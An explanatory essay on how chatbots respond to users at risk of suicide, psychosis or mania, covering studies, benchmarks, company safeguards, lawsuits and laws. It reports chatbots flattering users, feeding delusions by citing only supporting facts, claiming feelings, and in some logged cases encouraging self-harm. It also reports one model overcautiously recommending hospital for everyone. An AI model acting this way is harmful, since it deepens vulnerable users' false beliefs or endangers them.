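If the woman's month of bad sleep turned out to be the start of a manic episode, she might not recognise that she was ill. She might feel wonderful on three hours a night and ask the chatbot to help her sell her flat and buy a house for the whole family. She wouldn't mention a crisis because she wouldn't think she was in one. A cheerful, well-organised plan would look like a good answer to her request.

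The risk may also emerge over many messages. Someone might write on Monday that her family would be better off without her, and on Thursday ask for help putting her papers in order. The second message looks like a routine request to anyone who hasn't read the first. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes this difficulty, including cases where the warning signs are in separate conversations.

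A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite evidence against it. Agreeing with a delusion can strengthen it, but telling a frightened person that she is talking nonsense may drive her away. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an example in which a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. In the recommended reply, ChatGPT acknowledges his fear, tells him plainly that no aircraft can take his thoughts, and suggests people he could talk to.

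#### How a false belief can grow

An agreeable chatbot can mislead someone without saying anything false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models this mathematically for a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence she gets.

A simpler example shows how it could work. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 10% chance that someone is spying on her through her phone, which is odds of 1 to 9. Of twelve relevant facts about the phone, six are twice as likely if someone is spying, and six are half as likely. Taken together they cancel out, so she should still believe 10%. But if the chatbot mentions only the six that support her suspicion, and she takes them for a fair selection, the odds become

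2⁶ × (1 / 9) = 64 / 9 ≈ 7 to 1

She now thinks the chance is about 88%. Every fact she heard was true, so making chatbots more accurate wouldn't fix this. The example explains how a suspicion grows but not how it becomes a delusion, because a perfect reasoner would give up the suspicion on hearing the other six facts.

#### What happened in real conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. Software labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. They kept only logs that contained signs of delusion, so their results show what such conversations look like but not how often they happen.

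The chatbots told these users that they or their ideas had great significance in 37.5% of messages, and claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2%. The paper gives two figures for sycophancy, more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. Neither figure measures excessive agreement well, because the category includes summarising what the user has just said, which therapists also do.

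The researchers manually checked every message the software had marked as suicidal and confirmed 69. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9% (about seven). Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was usually GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced as ChatGPT's default.

Conversations lasted more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. Affection might keep people talking, or people who are already attached might both talk longer and say so.

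#### Simulated patients

Researchers can't ethically put people with psychosis in front of a chatbot to see what goes wrong, so they simulate these users. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 30 kinds of user. Each combined one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or permission for something risky. Each simulated user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations.

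A second model rated how concerning the replies were, from 1 to 10. Replies became more concerning as conversations went on. Those to users with psychosis and users with mania were the most concerning and worsened fastest. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that ordinary support can make an illness worse. For example, the kind of encouragement that may help a timid person apply for a job may also lead a manic person to spend her savings.

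The chatbots differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, GPT-5 averaged 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude models had also simulated the users and rated the chatbots, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had the lowest score when GPT-5 did both instead. The simulated users were trying to provoke bad replies, so these scores don't show how often ordinary users get such replies.

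When researchers rewrote a chatbot's first seriously worrying message to be safer and let the conversation continue, its later replies were also safer for at least five more turns.

### Current models compared with clinicians

The broadest test of recent models is *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, September 2026). It had 33 models, in 125 set-ups, talk to 200 simulated patients for up to 20 turns. Of these patients, 160 were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. Six clinicians rated 151 conversations, and the researchers used their ratings to check an automated judge, which then scored the rest.

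GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 98.96 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5 had the highest score for handling risk, 96.11. On average, models scored 99.8 for avoiding bad judgments but only 79.9 for exploring the risk, for example by finding out what was putting the person in danger and what was protecting her. The worst set-up scored only 22.1 on exploration. A chatbot that gives the woman a helpline number without asking what she meant by "better off without me" may sound responsible without establishing how much danger she is in.

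Two K-Bench authors worked at Kivira Health, and one has since moved to OpenAI. The team keeps the test conversations secret so companies can't train their models on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to check.

#### The middle of the scale

Chatbots judge suicide risk best when it is very low or very high. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which McBain and colleagues asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had sorted the questions by how risky a direct answer would be. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest questions, and all three chatbots refused the most dangerous ones. Between these extremes, the chatbots were about as likely to answer a high-risk question as a low-risk one.

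The review also describes a study of simulated veterans in which chatbots rated the most urgent cases as less serious than clinicians did, and the least urgent as more serious. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran. Overrating the risk can also do harm, because someone who mentions a passing dark thought and is told to go to hospital may never mention one again.

These experiments used older models, and newer ones seem to be better at this. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) measured agreement with clinician-written examples on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. With suitable instructions, every language model tested scored between 0.80 and 0.90, and GPT-5.5 did best. However, all methods had difficulty distinguishing general distress from passive suicidal thoughts, such as wishing not to wake up. People seeking emotional support also don't usually begin by giving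 the chatbot an expert's instructions on risk assessment.

Clinicians also find the middle of the scale hard. Pairs of clinicians in the K-Bench study chose the same level of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) likewise found that an automated judge's ratings matched clinicians' ratings more closely when the risk was imminent and the person had disclosed a lot. Some of the apparent error in chatbots' judgments is therefore disagreement among clinicians about the right answer. When the risk is unclear, a chatbot can only ask another question, whereas a clinician can also phone a colleague or see the patient again in a few days.

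Some chatbots may not ask suicidal users to say more. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees assessed OLMo-2-32b, an openly available model. It became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of suicide risk increased, which is the opposite of good clinical practice. Someone who has finally disclosed suicidal thoughts may feel dismissed when they most need support. The study tested only this model, which few people confide in.

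### What people at risk report

Among Varadarajan and colleagues' participants, 74.8% found using AI for support helpful or relieving often or very often, and 3.0% found it harmful or destabilising that often. The 51.5% who had had active or passive suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about as much benefit as the other participants but more of almost every kind of harm.

| Reported cost | How much higher among people with suicidal thoughts (d) |
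|---|---|
| Harm-facilitating behaviour by the chatbot | 0.57 |
| Reliance on AI | 0.47 |
| Harmful or destabilising experiences | 0.42 |
| Attachment to a particular AI | 0.35 |

Harm-facilitating behaviour meant encouraging or normalising something harmful, discouraging the person from talking to others, or reinforcing an ungrounded belief. Of the whole sample, 54.0% had encountered at least one of these, compared with 44.1% of people without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% of those with them, and 90.5% of the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital that year. These figures include people who encountered such behaviour only once or twice, so they don't mean that half of all users regularly get dangerous replies.

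The survey also asked what chatbots had suggested and what people did afterwards. People whose chatbot had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of having contacted someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00). People whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support were not clearly more likely to have contacted a professional (odds ratio 1.09).

These results don't justify having chatbots recommend friends instead of helplines. The confidence interval for the second odds ratio runs from 0.66 to 1.86, so a substantial benefit is still possible. Chatbots had suggested professional help to 89.1% of participants, which left few others for comparison, and most of the sample already had a therapist or a prescription.

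None of these correlations shows what caused what. Participants recalled up to a year of conversations in a single survey. A chatbot may have made some people worse, but people who were already worse would also have raised more dangerous subjects, giving it more chances to respond badly. Someone who feels hopeless may remember the same reply as more discouraging than she would have in a better month. If a user mentions a kind friend, the chatbot is more likely to suggest phoning him, but she is also more likely to phone him without the suggestion. Researchers would have to assign the suggestion at random to find out whether it helps.

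People at higher risk of suicide were also less keen on being referred to someone else. Participants ranked six replies to a message about wanting to die. Those without suicidal thoughts clearly preferred replies that offered crisis resources or contact with a human over replies that continued the conversation, but those with two or more signs of high risk had almost no preference. Some had said they feared what a professional might do. A chatbot could ask what makes contacting someone difficult before repeating a crisis line number.

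### How many people this concerns

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) gives the number of weekly users at the time as more than 800 million:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users may be in both groups.

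These estimates are rough because small errors matter a great deal when counting something rare. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors alone would account for 400,000 of the 1.2 million. The software would also miss people who only hint at what they mean. The total also doesn't show that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal. Elbarbary and colleagues cite a survey in which 5.2% of American adults reported serious thoughts of suicide, so many people in danger will write to any service with this many users.

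A low failure rate isn't enough with this many people. If 1% of the 1.2 million got a harmful reply, that would be 12,000 people every week.

### What the companies have changed

OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025 with advice from more than 170 clinicians. The company tested the old and new versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind. It then used software to measure what share of the replies met its standards.

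| Subject of the conversation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% |

In test conversations about suicide and self-harm, failures fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 60%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI estimated that failures fell by 65% in real conversations. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o counted 52% fewer undesirable replies about suicide, though they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

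Chatbot safeguards have been particularly weak in long conversations. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations, and that its filters had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. In May 2026 it announced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. OpenAI reported that performance improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant.

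Those percentages are hard to interpret without the starting figures. A rise from 20% to 30% safe replies and a rise from 60% to 90% are both improvements of 50%, but after the first, the chatbot would still usually fail. The results also come from OpenAI's own tests of its models. K-Bench gives some outside support for the claim that recent models are much safer. However, its conversations end after 20 turns, while some of the users Moore and colleagues studied exchanged tens of thousands of messages.

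Other changes involve people the user already knows. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can send parents a safety notification. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a "trusted contact" feature that would let adults choose someone for ChatGPT to notify when they may need support. This could help someone who can't bring herself to worry a good friend, provided she sets it up while she is well. Moore and colleagues report that Anthropic has also added mental-health safeguards to Claude and that Character.ai announced an end to open-ended role play for under-18s.

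### Lawsuits and legal duties

Seven lawsuits in November 2025 accused OpenAI of contributing to dependency, delusions and suicides, according to Moore and colleagues. A month later, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". By February 2026, a court had grouped several of the ChatGPT cases in a single California proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had said they would file more.

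More lawsuits followed. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports that a Canadian mother sued in June, and CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* adds that she blames the chatbot's design. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT deepened his delusions. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

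These are allegations, and the first public account of each case usually comes from one side. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment because early filings often leave out relevant circumstances. Chat logs can show exactly what ChatGPT wrote, but courts will have to decide case by case what the person would have done without it.

State laws on companion chatbots took effect in New York in November 2025 and in California (SB 243) in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and California's also lets people sue if a violation injures them. Both define a companion chatbot by what it does, such as sustaining a relationship over many conversations, so companies may dispute whether a general-purpose chatbot counts.

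A company could meet the duty to refer people by showing a telephone number. This is worth doing, since it costs nothing and may save someone's life. But the duty doesn't require the chatbot to ask a good question first, or to notice a delusion in someone who never mentions suicide.

### A notebook can't agree or raise the alarm

If the woman writes in her notebook that people are spying on her through her phone, she won't get more reasons to believe it, but she also won't be told that a month without sleep can make people suspicious. She might reread the entry after a better night and see that something was wrong, though people with delusions often can't.

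If someone writes in a journal that their family would be better off without them, nobody else will know unless they share it. A chatbot could ask whether they are thinking of killing themselves and urge them to phone a friend or, in the United States, to call or text 988. But it could also make the idea seem reasonable. A journal is therefore safer than a chatbot that responds badly, but less useful than one that responds well. Someone in this position needs help from another person, whether they have been confiding in a journal or a chatbot.
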